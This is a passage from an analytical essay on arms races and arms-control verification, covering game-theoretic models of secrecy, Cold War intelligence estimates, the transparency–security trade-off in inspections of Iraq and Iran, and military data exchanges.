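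They also never run out of money. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, ridiculed a 1958 study for this reason. The study assumed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that this might drive the West to build half a million. At the prices of the time, half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product, and a real government would have stopped building long before that.

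### Theories in which states choose how much to arm

*Secrecy and the arms race* (McGuire, 1965) applies reasoning from the economics of duopoly, a market with only two sellers, to two powers that each regard the other as the main threat. Each seller in a duopoly has to decide how much to produce while guessing what the other will do. Secrecy matters because it changes each power's estimate of the other, but a higher estimate does not necessarily lead to more weapons. Wohlstetter argues that an inflated threat can discourage a response by making it look futile. His example is McNamara's chief argument against a large missile defence system, which was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm it.

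In Fearon's 2011 model, secrecy raises the level of arms even though neither side misjudges what the other has now. Each side builds one unit at a time and can win by attacking once it has *m* times as many units as its rival. Both keep building until neither could win by adding a unit before the other responds. If *m* is 1.5, they stop at three units each, because a fourth would give an advantage of only 4 to 3. If a state could add two units before its rival noticed, it could win from four units each by building up to 6 against 4, so both sides would have to build five. Both sides therefore need fewer weapons when they can detect new building sooner.

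Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, argue that states create the uncertainty themselves. Neither state in their models has any private information at the start. The states invest in their forces, bargain, and go to war if the bargaining fails. If a rival confidently expects a state to buy 100 tanks and offers terms to match, the state could secretly buy 50 and get the same terms. But if the rival expected that, it would offer less, and 100 tanks would be worth buying again. Each state therefore has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its forces, even though this can lead to war. If this is right, secrecy is part of the decision to arm, and a state will not give it up merely because both sides would be safer without it.

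Hidden arming can also lead to an attack instead of a race. In Debs and Monteiro (2014), *Known Unknowns*, a state considers a military investment that would quickly shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the rival might miss it, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose the rival would lose 10 units from a preventive war and 50 from the state getting the new weapons. It should attack whenever it thinks the chance of secret arming is above one in five. If the chance is one in four, three out of four such attacks will hit a country that was not arming.

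Accurate counts would help in Fearon's model and in Debs and Monteiro's, but they would help much less if the uncertainty were about motives. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that would almost certainly both prefer that neither acquired new weapons, with a small chance that either is a type that always arms. A state that is only slightly nervous may arm because of that chance, and a calmer one may arm because the nervous one might. Under some conditions, this reasoning spreads until an arms race is certain. If the chance of facing a state that always arms is small enough, however, exchanging messages can bring the probability of a race close to zero.

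### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The United States twice overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build weapons that could reach it. At an air display near Moscow in July 1955, Soviet bombers apparently flew past, circled out of sight and flew past again, so Western observers counted some of them twice. By 1956, American analysts were forecasting as many as 800 Soviet long-range bombers by 1960.

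| | High American forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap | About 800 long-range bombers by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Missile gap | 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 | Four launchers for its first ICBM, at one complex |

The U-2 began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Its photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed none of the new Bison bombers. That summer Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for, largely to buy B-52 bombers. The United States kept building B-52s until 1962, for a total of 744.

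Missiles were harder to count because analysts did not know where to look. A U-2 could photograph a known airfield, but a missile complex could be anywhere along thousands of miles of railway. In April 1960 a small group of military and intelligence analysts concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. They were nearly right, but they could not prove that there were no others, and some still defended the official forecast of 140 to 200 missiles by mid-1961.

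The Corona satellites made it possible to search for missile sites. They dropped exposed film in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. The first cameras could make out objects about 12 metres across, which was enough to find a large building site but not to examine a missile. Gresham thinks that American estimates improved somewhat with the U-2 and became credible only with Corona and other new sources. The first successful flight, in August 1960, narrowed the range of estimates, but according to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, only a satellite mission in late 1961 definitively proved that no missile fields were hidden in Siberia. The CIA (1975) described the affair as "an information gap of major proportions" and credited spies and intercepted communications, as well as photographs, with closing it.

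The official estimate of 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961 was still at least twice the true number. In October 1963 the intelligence agencies put the first-generation force at four launchers in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*. By then the Soviet Union had more and better missiles.

### What the corrected count changed

If ignorance of Soviet numbers was driving American purchases, those purchases should have slowed once American officials knew the numbers. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that he and his deputy took three or four weeks in early 1961 to conclude that the missile gap favoured the United States. He remembered the United States having about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. Yet the United States deployed most of its missile force after that. In late 1966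 his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, and putting multiple warheads on some of them.

One explanation is that satellites showed only what the Soviet Union already had, while planners were worried about what it would build next. A missile ordered in 1961 would face whatever the Soviet Union had built by 1965 or 1970. Another is that the American armed services wanted the missiles for their own reasons. McNamara listed their requests for fiscal 1963 in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The Air Force, which operated Minuteman, wanted 600 of them in hardened silos and no more Polaris missiles, which the Navy carried on submarines. The Navy wanted 160 Polaris missiles and 100 Minuteman. McNamara recommended 96 Polaris and 100 Minuteman,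 plus 50 mobile Minuteman. Air Force intelligence gave a higher estimate of the Soviet force than the other services did, but that cannot explain why the Air Force wanted none of the new missiles on submarines.

Uncertainty and self-interest can also work together. McNamara thought the Air Force had made its high estimate in good faith, and that there was room for disagreement because so little was known. The estimate the CIA (1961) circulated that June included separate positions from the State Department and from Army and Navy intelligence. Better photographs from the Corona satellites left less room for each service to believe what suited it. They may well have prevented an even larger build-up, since McNamara was able to refuse much of what the Air Force wanted, but we can't know how large the build-up would have been without them.

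### Forecasts that were too low

Wohlstetter found that American defence secretaries usually underestimated future Soviet missile and bomber numbers, although the missile gap had given many people the impression that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces. He collected 51 long-term predictions that the secretaries made between 1962 and 1971 and compared them with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The low end of the predicted range never exceeded the true number, the middle exceeded it twice, and the high end reached it only nine times.

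On average, the middle forecast for ICBMs was 67 percent of the actual number. This overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because many of the launchers already existed or were under construction when they wrote. Wohlstetter adjusted for this and found that the actual increase in ICBMs was about three times the predicted one. He also pointed out that during the missile gap, Americans had underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much as they had overestimated the ICBMs.

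These figures are a serious problem for the idea that exaggerated counts drove the race after 1962. American officials were still predicting that the Soviet ICBM force would level off when it passed the American one, and the United States did not add launchers in response. In the equation, *e* was negative for most of the decade, and the American *r* for launchers seems to have been small.

But Wohlstetter counted only launchers and bombers. In the 1967 budget, American officials hedged against Soviet defences and multiple warheads by putting more warheads on the same number of missiles. An official could underestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would build and still overprepare for what those missiles might do. Wohlstetter's test also shows that forecasts did not improve much as satellites did, since the Americans learned more about existing Soviet forces but kept misjudging what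 the Soviet leadership would decide next.

### A race in plain view

Secrecy cannot be necessary for an arms race if rivals race even when they can count each other's weapons. The usual example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Battleships took two or three years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, and Germany published its building programme in a series of navy laws. In 1912 Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, announced how large a lead Britain meant to keep. The two governments understood each other's plans fairly well but disagreed about whether Germany should have a fleet that could challenge Britain's.

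Fear of hidden production did speed up the naval race between Britain and Germany for a year or so, although the race had begun before the scare and continued after it. In 1909 British ministers came to suspect that Germany was secretly collecting guns and armour so that it could build ships faster than its law allowed. They warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 modern battleships and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. Britain ordered eight in 1909 instead of the planned four. Germany had nine in the spring of 1912. One source of the alarm was Herbert Mulliner, the head of a British company that made heavy naval guns and wanted orders for them.

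### Ambiguity that replaces weapons

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that openness can make a weak state arm. In the model, a small power can try to acquire advanced weapons and can then admit or refuse inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power decides whether to attack. Some types of big power always attack and some never do, but an opportunist attacks only if it thinks the small power is unarmed.

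Suppose, using invented numbers, that the small power would lose 100 in an attack, or 80 if it had weapons to defend itself. If inspectors reveal everything, the chance of an attack is 50 percent when it is unarmed and 10 percent when it is armed. Having the weapons then cuts its expected loss from 50 to 8, a gain of 42. If nobody can see whether it is armed, having the weapons does not change the chance of an attack. They help only if an attack comes, so the gain is just 10 even if the chance of an attack is 50 percent. A weapons programme that costs 20, after allowing for the chance that it fails, is therefore worthwhile with inspections but not without them. If the programme costs 6, the small power will sometimes arm in secret, and this possibility protects it when it is unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström call this effect "deterrence by doubt" and suggest that Saddam Hussein relied on it after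 he had given up his forbidden weapons.

The result depends on the cost of weapons. If they are so expensive that the small power would not buy them even if its arsenal were visible, the big power gains nothing by tolerating ambiguity. Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack a country that turns out to be armed. The small power may be worse off as a result, even when the big power benefits from the reduced spread of weapons. Baliga and Sjöström's model has one strong state and one weak one, so it fits a suspected nuclear programme better than a race between equals. Its main lesson for inspections is that the small power resists them partly because it fears attack, since the big power cannot promise to leave an unarmed country alone. If it could, the small power would have less to lose by letting inspectors in.

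### When better information raises the risk of war

*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) questions the assumption that a government with better information is less likely to end up at war. In Fey's model, one country does not know its chance of winning and considers every value between 0 and 100 percent equally likely. It receives one imperfect piece of news, which is more likely to be good if its true chance of winning is high. It then demands a share of a disputed prize, and its rival, which knows the true odds, accepts or fights.

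Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10. With no news, the country's best demand is 90, and the chance of war is 80 percent. Bad news makes the country cut its demand to 70, but it also means the rival is more likely to be strong. The chance that the rival refuses and war follows rises to 84 percent, even though the country knows more and demands less. Fey finds that bad news makes war more likely whenever the combined cost of war is less than a quarter of the prize. Good news can also make war more likely when war is very costly, because it leads the country to demand too much.

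With these numbers, good news cuts the risk of war to about 67 percent. The two kinds of news are equally likely, so the average risk still falls, from 80 to about 76 percent. Fey also shows that with many pieces of news, the risk almost always rises in some cases, although it must eventually disappear as the uncertainty does. His model is about war and takes each side's forces as given, so it does not show that information speeds up arming. It does suggest that a few inspections or overflights may not calm a dispute when they give only a partial picture.

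### Questions to ask about a particular build-up

1. Would the state have bought the same weapons with an accurate count of its rival's forces?
2. What did its planners believe when they made the decision? Documents from the time are better evidence than later recollections.
3. Which figure in the range did they use to decide how much to buy?
4. Were they unsure about current numbers, performance, future production or purpose?
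5. After the estimate changed, did new orders change too? Deliveries are a poor guide because they can reflect decisions made years earlier.
6. Did the rival respond to those purchases, or was it carrying out a plan that it already had?
7. What would the rival do if it learned the truth? If it might attack a state that turned out to be weak, that state may need some assurance before it can afford to be open.

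## Deciding how much to reveal

When a build-up does come from something the rival cannot see, the obvious remedy is to let the rival look, though this can reveal too much. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no forbidden missiles will also learn where the fuel is and which hangars are empty. The host has to find a level of access that reassures the rival without helping it to attack, and sometimes no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman built their model of arms control to work out when it does.

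### The two states in the model

One state, the monitor, worries that its rival, the host, will arm. The host chooses whether to arm and whether to let the monitor inspect. In each period the two states bargain over how to divide something worth 1 in total. The monitor either offers the host a share or ends the bargaining by taking costly action against it, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions, support for a coup or a matching build-up.

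If the monitor makes an offer, the host decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or refuses. A host that accepts can still try to arm in secret. If the attempt succeeds, everyone knows at once, because the host wants to use its new strength to demand more. If it fails, the monitor is more likely to detect it when the host is open.

Openness also affects how a conflict would go. Inspection teams may include spies who recruit informants or record targets, so the monitor may do better in a fight against an open host than against a closed one.

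Without a deal, the host stays closed and tries to arm, and the monitor tolerates this, arms in response or attacks. Under a deal, the host promises not to arm, and the monitor gives it a larger share in return. If the monitor catches the host cheating, it withdraws that reward.

### A deal without access

Suppose first that the host stays closed, so the monitor relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. The condition for a deal is the familiar one, now with the discount on future gains, δ, and with the value of the new weapons, *G*, written out as *W* − *V*:

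δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| *S* | What the two sides together gain by keeping the deal | 2 |
| *k* | Cost of an attempt to arm | 0.05 |
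| *W* | What the host can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons | 14 |
| *V* | What the host can expect if the monitor catches and punishes it | 6 |

The numbers are invented. With δ at 0.95, a prize worth 1 in every period is worth 20 in total, so *W* means the new weapons would bring the host well over half of everything in dispute.

The right side, the temptation to cheat, is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × (14 − 6), or 0.71. The left side, the expected penalty, is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal therefore holds only if τ is at least about 0.30. At that level, a host that kept trying would still have a better than one in four chance of arming before the monitor caught it, but cheating would not be worthwhile because the host would probably lose the reward first.

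The required chance of detection depends heavily on how quickly the host could arm. If λ doubles to 0.2, τ has to be about 0.72. A country with skilled nuclear engineers therefore needs closer watching than one without them. The required chance also depends on how much difference the weapons would make. If *W* were 10 instead of 14, a τ of 0.08 would be enough. For example, Coe and Vaynman say that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few extra weapons would make less difference.

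### A deal with access

If the monitor cannot see enough from outside, the host can open up. The first condition still applies, with a higher τ and with *S* and *V* adjusted for the possibility that the monitor attacks while the host is open. There is also a second condition:

1 + δ*M* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*C*] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

Here *M* is what the monitor could expect from a conflict it started while the host was open. *C*, which is 6 in this example, is what the host could expect after closing again and returning to no deal. The left side adds together what each could get by breaking the deal openly. The monitor would do this by using what it has learned, and the host by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm. The 1 is the current period's prize, which they divide before either can break the deal. The right side, 20, is everything there is to share. If the left side is larger, no division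 can keep both in the deal.

With the same numbers, closing and arming is worth 6.41 to the host, so *M* can be at most about 13.25. The monitor could expect 12 against a closed host. The table adds three invented levels of access and assumes that the host loses whatever the monitor gains in a conflict.

| Access | Chance of detection | Chance needed | *M* | Left side of the second condition | Result |
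|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.30 | 12 | Does not apply | Fails because the host would cheat |
| Limited | 0.50 | 0.36 | 13 | 19.76 | Holds |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.42 | 14 | 20.71 | Fails because the access is too useful in a conflict |

With unlimited access the monitor would catch every attempt, but the deal would still fail. The required chance of detection also rises with exposure, because a monitor that could do better in a conflict has to keep more for itself and can offer the host less. If even limited access raised *M* to 13.5, none of the three levels would work. Coe and Vaynman call this a severe transparency–security trade-off.

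If access revealed nothing useful in a conflict, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, even if the host could arm very quickly. A monitor that saw everything would learn of cheating immediately and be no worse off than if it had never made the deal.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and on what else the host keeps nearby. Plants that produce nuclear material for bombs are large, few and slow. But turning the material into a weapon takes little space and looks much like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants also has less to lose from an inspection than one in which the army runs the plants and helps keep the government in power.

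The model assumes that the monitor never accuses an innocent host. Coe and Vaynman say that occasional false alarms would not change their results much, but frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain, because a host that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. That was a serious problem in their first case.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It kept sanctions in place and sent inspectors from the IAEA and the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). According to the book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared items in 1991, along with records that could have proved their destruction. By 2003 Iraq had no such weapons, and the United States invaded largely because it believed Iraq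 still had them.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off prevented a deal that would have left both countries better off. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, which had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Organization. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, reported that this organisation provided Saddam's innermost protection and had worked with the Special Republican Guard to conceal weapons material. Anyone who learned how it hid the material might also learn how to kill him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

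They had good reason to worry. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow Saddam, and at UNSCOM's request it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Press reports said that information obtained through UNSCOM's work helped the Americans choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes. American officials replied that Iraq was to blame for using the same institutions to guard both the weapons and the regime.

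In a separate operation, American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment, without its knowledge, to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM was used to pursue regime change, but Iraq had no way to check that.

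The trade-off is a good explanation for the disputes over palaces and security offices in the later 1990s, but a weaker one for the earlier years, because Iraq then had weapons secrets to keep. In September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons work. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq also refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it equated having inspectors in the country with continued sanctions.

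*Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that Saddam's main problem was that he came to doubt the sanctions would ever end. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors. The chapter accepts that fear for the regime's survival mattered too, especially after 1998. In the model, doubting that sanctions will end amounts to setting the host's reward at zero. The left side of the first condition is then zero, so even perfect detection cannot make a deal hold.

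*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a related problem for Iraq. Admitting more about its past weapons and continuing to deny them both made it less likely that the sanctions would end. American officials saw admissions as proof of earlier lies and demanded more. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates.

According to *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023), scholars have found no evidence in millions of pages of Iraqi records that Saddam wanted to keep rivals guessing about whether he had weapons of mass destruction. Baliga and Sjöström had used this supposed strategy to illustrate deterrence by doubt. The Iraqi general who coined that phrase later said that Saddam had never hinted at having the weapons.

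Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group established that the weapons were gone, so inspections could in principle have done the same. But the Survey Group worked in a country that American forces had occupied. The argument also depends on what Washington wanted. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who think the main aim was to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism and those who think it was to preserve and extend American dominance. Debs and Monteiro take the first view, arguing on the blog Duck of Minerva that the main motive was to stop a suspected nuclear programme. If the second view is right, better inspections might have made the war harder to justify without removing the reason for it.

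### Ships, aircraft and armies between the world wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back competition to build them until the mid-1930s. The treaties had no inspectors and did not need any, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers would have reported a forbidden one long before it was ready. The British navy's leadership, the Admiralty, told the cabinet in 1932 that investigating the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". A country could have exceeded its tonnage limits slightly without being noticed, but that would have made little difference.

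The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A factory that made passenger aircraft could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians. Inspectors could have checked such limits. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament closely after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted it had worked. France wanted inspections in any new agreement.

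Britain refused inspections at home. The Admiralty said that in some respects its stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level" that was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The United States was also worried about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

One of Britain's concerns does not quite fit the model, because the danger was that an ally would lose confidence, not that it would attack. Under the Locarno treaty, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little that promise was worth. A government deciding how much to reveal therefore has to consider everyone who might learn what inspectors find.

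### The Cold War

A 1951 CIA report pointed out that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. The report compared what each side would learn by accident and recommended limiting the inspections to protect American information. Any host would find the same comparison useful before it offers access.

Coe and Vaynman find that most later agreements covered only what each side could monitor for itself. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze the number of strategic weapons failed, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led to an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites.

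The INF Treaty of 1987 banned smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellite. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

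In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders concluded that their military had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so inspectors might embarrass the generals but would not change the balance of power.

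### Domestic politics and the wish for superiority

Many scholars blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement only because its monitoring is too weak to satisfy them, and that the monitoring is weak because each side fears what stronger monitoring would reveal. The Soviet change of mind over the INF Treaty makes it hard to separate the two explanations. If the military exaggerated the danger of inspections to protect itself, then part of the trade-off came from domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman measure the severity of the trade-off by what officials believed, and those officials often worked for the institutions that inspectors would have visited.

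A state may also refuse an agreement because it wants to be superior. Coe and Vaynman answer that such a state should still prefer to get its superiority through a treaty, which costs less than an arms buildup. But the weaker side would then have to accept inferiority in writing, perhaps in return for something else. In 1964 the Soviet Union was far behind in strategic missiles, and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had caught up. Its wish to catch up would explain why the 1964 proposal failed and the 1972 one succeeded about as well as better satellites do.

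The strongest evidence for the trade-off comes from the years between the world wars, when the same governments limited ships but failed to limit aircraft. A general wish for superiority or a dislike of treaties would not explain that difference. British officials also expressed their fear of inspectors in confidential papers, so it was not just an excuse they gave foreign governments.

The three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman show that the trade-off hindered agreement in all three, but they do not show how much less the states would have spent without it.

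### Why better sensors may not help

In the model, access raises both τ and *M*, and a better sensor may do the same. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) therefore argues that new technology can make agreements easier or harder to reach. Sensors that work from outside a country help because they would collect information with or without an agreement. Those that need the host's permission are more of a problem, because the host has to know what else they could collect.

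Vaynman calls the solution "demonstrable control", which means limiting what a tool collects and proving to the host that the limit works. An engineer can fix a mounted camera's direction and resolution, but a human inspector can look anywhere, and nobody can prove what the inspector will remember. Still, the host knows what human eyes can do. The monitor might have to explain how a secret new sensor works to show that it is harmless, which could reveal the monitor's own secrets.

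| Technology | Use from outside the country | Control over what it collects with the host's permission | Vaynman's overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Much better and cheaper coverage | Mostly irrelevant, since they need no permission | Agreements more likely |
| Drones | Good for checking one place, but the other side may shoot them down | Poor, because they can easily change course | More likely if used from outside, less likely if used inside |
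| AI | Faster analysis, with unpredictable mistakes | Very poor, because states keep the methods secret and cannot fully explain them | Agreements less likely |
| 3D printing | Hackers may be able to see what a networked printer makes | Good, because the host can share selected digital records | Mixed |

AI adds a further difficulty because it can combine scraps of information that seem harmless. A host used to have a fair idea of what to hide from a visitor, but now it has to guess what the visitor's computers could work out from a few photographs and the data they already hold. AI has improved greatly since 2021, which makes this worry more serious and Vaynman's doubts about the reliability of image recognition less so. The same trade-off arises when inspectors want to see inside a data centre.

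New technology can also help a state cheat. AI can produce false satellite images, and 3D printers could make parts for weapons a state had supposedly put out of use. If both sides know that hiding has become easier, the monitor will ask for more access, and the host will have more to lose by granting it.

### Ways to ease the trade-off

The safest approach is to limit only what each side can already see from outside, as the naval treaties and SALT I did. Each side can also promise, at little risk, not to hide those weapons from satellites. Vaynman recommends relying more on commercial satellite images, which a government can publish as evidence of a violation without revealing what its own spy satellites can do. But competition may shift to whatever is harder to see. Spending on other weapons continued while the naval treaties held, and a limit on missile launchers does not stop a country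 from putting more warheads on each missile.

Where outside observation is not enough, the parties can narrow the question inspectors must answer. The INF sensor only had to show whether a missile was of the banned type. For nuclear warheads, researchers are working on "information barriers", which withhold sensitive measurements from the inspector, and on tests that confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their design. Managed access similarly limits what inspectors can learn when they visit a whole site.

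Both sides then have to be able to trust the device. The host may suspect that it records more than it shows, while the monitor may suspect that the host has tampered with it. Vaynman suggests that the two sides build such tools together from the start, as American and Soviet experts sometimes did even when relations were tense.

The parties can also choose to monitor an activity that takes place away from other secrets. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Critics saw this as a gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have rejected an agreement that covered the bases, since visits to them could have given the United States targets for a later attack.

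Another option is to limit who sees what inspectors find. A neutral body could have full access and report only whether the host is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides have to trust the body to report any cheating it finds and keep everything else secret. UNSCOM lost that trust partly because it depended on equipment and experts from governments with their own interests in Iraq. Springer reported that in March 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. That would make spying harder, but a body without its own satellites or intercepts will still need help from governments that have them.

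Special rules for the most sensitive places are a compromise between full access and none. In 1996 UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, agreed on rules of this kind with Iraq, but the United States and other allies complained that the rules were a concession, according to the Washington Institute.

Iran is now raising similar objections to the IAEA. American and Israeli forces bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and February 2026. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused the IAEA's director general of passing information to Iran's enemies. A week later, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the country was under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed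 while it is under threat* (2026).

Nuclear Engineering International reports that Eslami has said routine inspections continue at sites that were not attacked, but that the agency cannot claim a right to inspect the bombed ones until there are rules for doing so. An inspector's account of a bombed site could tell the attackers what they had missed, so Iran would have a reason to refuse whether or not it was hiding anything forbidden. American officials faced the same ambiguity in Iraq, and many took refusal as proof of guilt.

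## Exchanging data and lists of personnel

Once a government has decided how much to reveal, it can start with a written declaration. It will usually accept this more readily than an inspection, because it controls what the declaration says and nobody has to enter a base. The parties have to agree on what each declaration will list, in how much detail, and how often it must be updated. They also need independent records to compare it with, since a state that is cheating can leave things out.

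*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends building agreements around declarations, even though a state will find it hard to prove that its list is complete. Once a state has made a declaration, the other side has to find only one discrepancy instead of working out everything the state is doing.

### Budgets and equipment

Governments have exchanged military data in several forms since the First World War.

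| Exchange | What it covers | Finest detail | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations *Armaments Year-Book* (1924–1940) | Organisation, strength and budgets of armed forces | Mostly national totals | Yearly |
| UN report on military spending (since 1980) | Spending on personnel, operations, equipment and research | Each armed service | Yearly |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms (since 1991) | Imports and exports of major weapons | Number of items for each trading partner | Yearly |
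| Vienna Document (since 1990) | Units, their personnel and their main weapons | Brigade or regiment, with its peacetime location | Yearly |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990 | Tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters | Each unit, with its location | Yearly, plus notice of large changes |

The League's members had promised each other "full and frank information" about their armaments. In practice, League officials compiled the *Year-Book* largely from laws, budgets and other documents that governments had already published. It covered about sixty countries by the 1930s, but a government could keep a force out of the *Year-Book* by leaving it out of its own publications. In the 1920s the German navy paid for forbidden rearmament from a secret fund run by Captain Walter Lohmann. The fund came to light in 1927, when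 a newspaper looked into the finances of a film company in which Lohmann had invested some of the money.

*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) describes a stricter method that a group of League experts proposed in 1933. Each government would report its military spending on the same standard form and reconcile the figures with its own national accounts. The experts tried this on the budgets of several countries and concluded that it would work. Jesse Burkhead, who examined budgets for Melman's study, was more doubtful. Officials can move money between accounts or charge it to unrelated headings, and he estimated that the US government could readily hide up to $100 million this way. Larger sums would be harder to hide, but Melman thought a government could still conceal the $400 to $800 million needed to build 200 to 400 large missiles.

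For years the Soviet Union published a defence budget of about 20 billion roubles or less. In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the real figure was 77.3 billion, and many Western analysts thought even this was too low.

Reporting to the UN is voluntary. The number of governments that reported their military spending peaked at 81 in 2002 and roughly halved by the late 2010s. The arms register received more than 120 reports in its best years, then declined similarly. The exporter and the importer should both report each sale to the register, so their reports can be checked against each other. These often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country counting a tank when it leaves the factory and the other when it arrives. Governments can also stop reporting for political reasons. China did so for about a decade from the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own arms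 sales to Taiwan.

The CFE treaty set legally binding limits, so a false entry in the exchanged data mattered more. Shortly before signing it, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment did not count. Western governments already had their own estimates of Soviet forces, so they noticed that the Soviet data differed from them. They held up ratification until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count the divisions' equipment and to destroy or convert some of what it had moved.

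Under the Vienna Document, the 57 countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange data on their forces and can check entries by visiting units. American officials complained for years that Russia left one of its newer combat aircraft, the Su-30SM, out of its data. A more basic weakness is that the data cover only where units are normally based, so they could not show that Russian units had left their bases to gather near Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22. Russia stopped supplying data in 2023 and left the CFE treaty that November.

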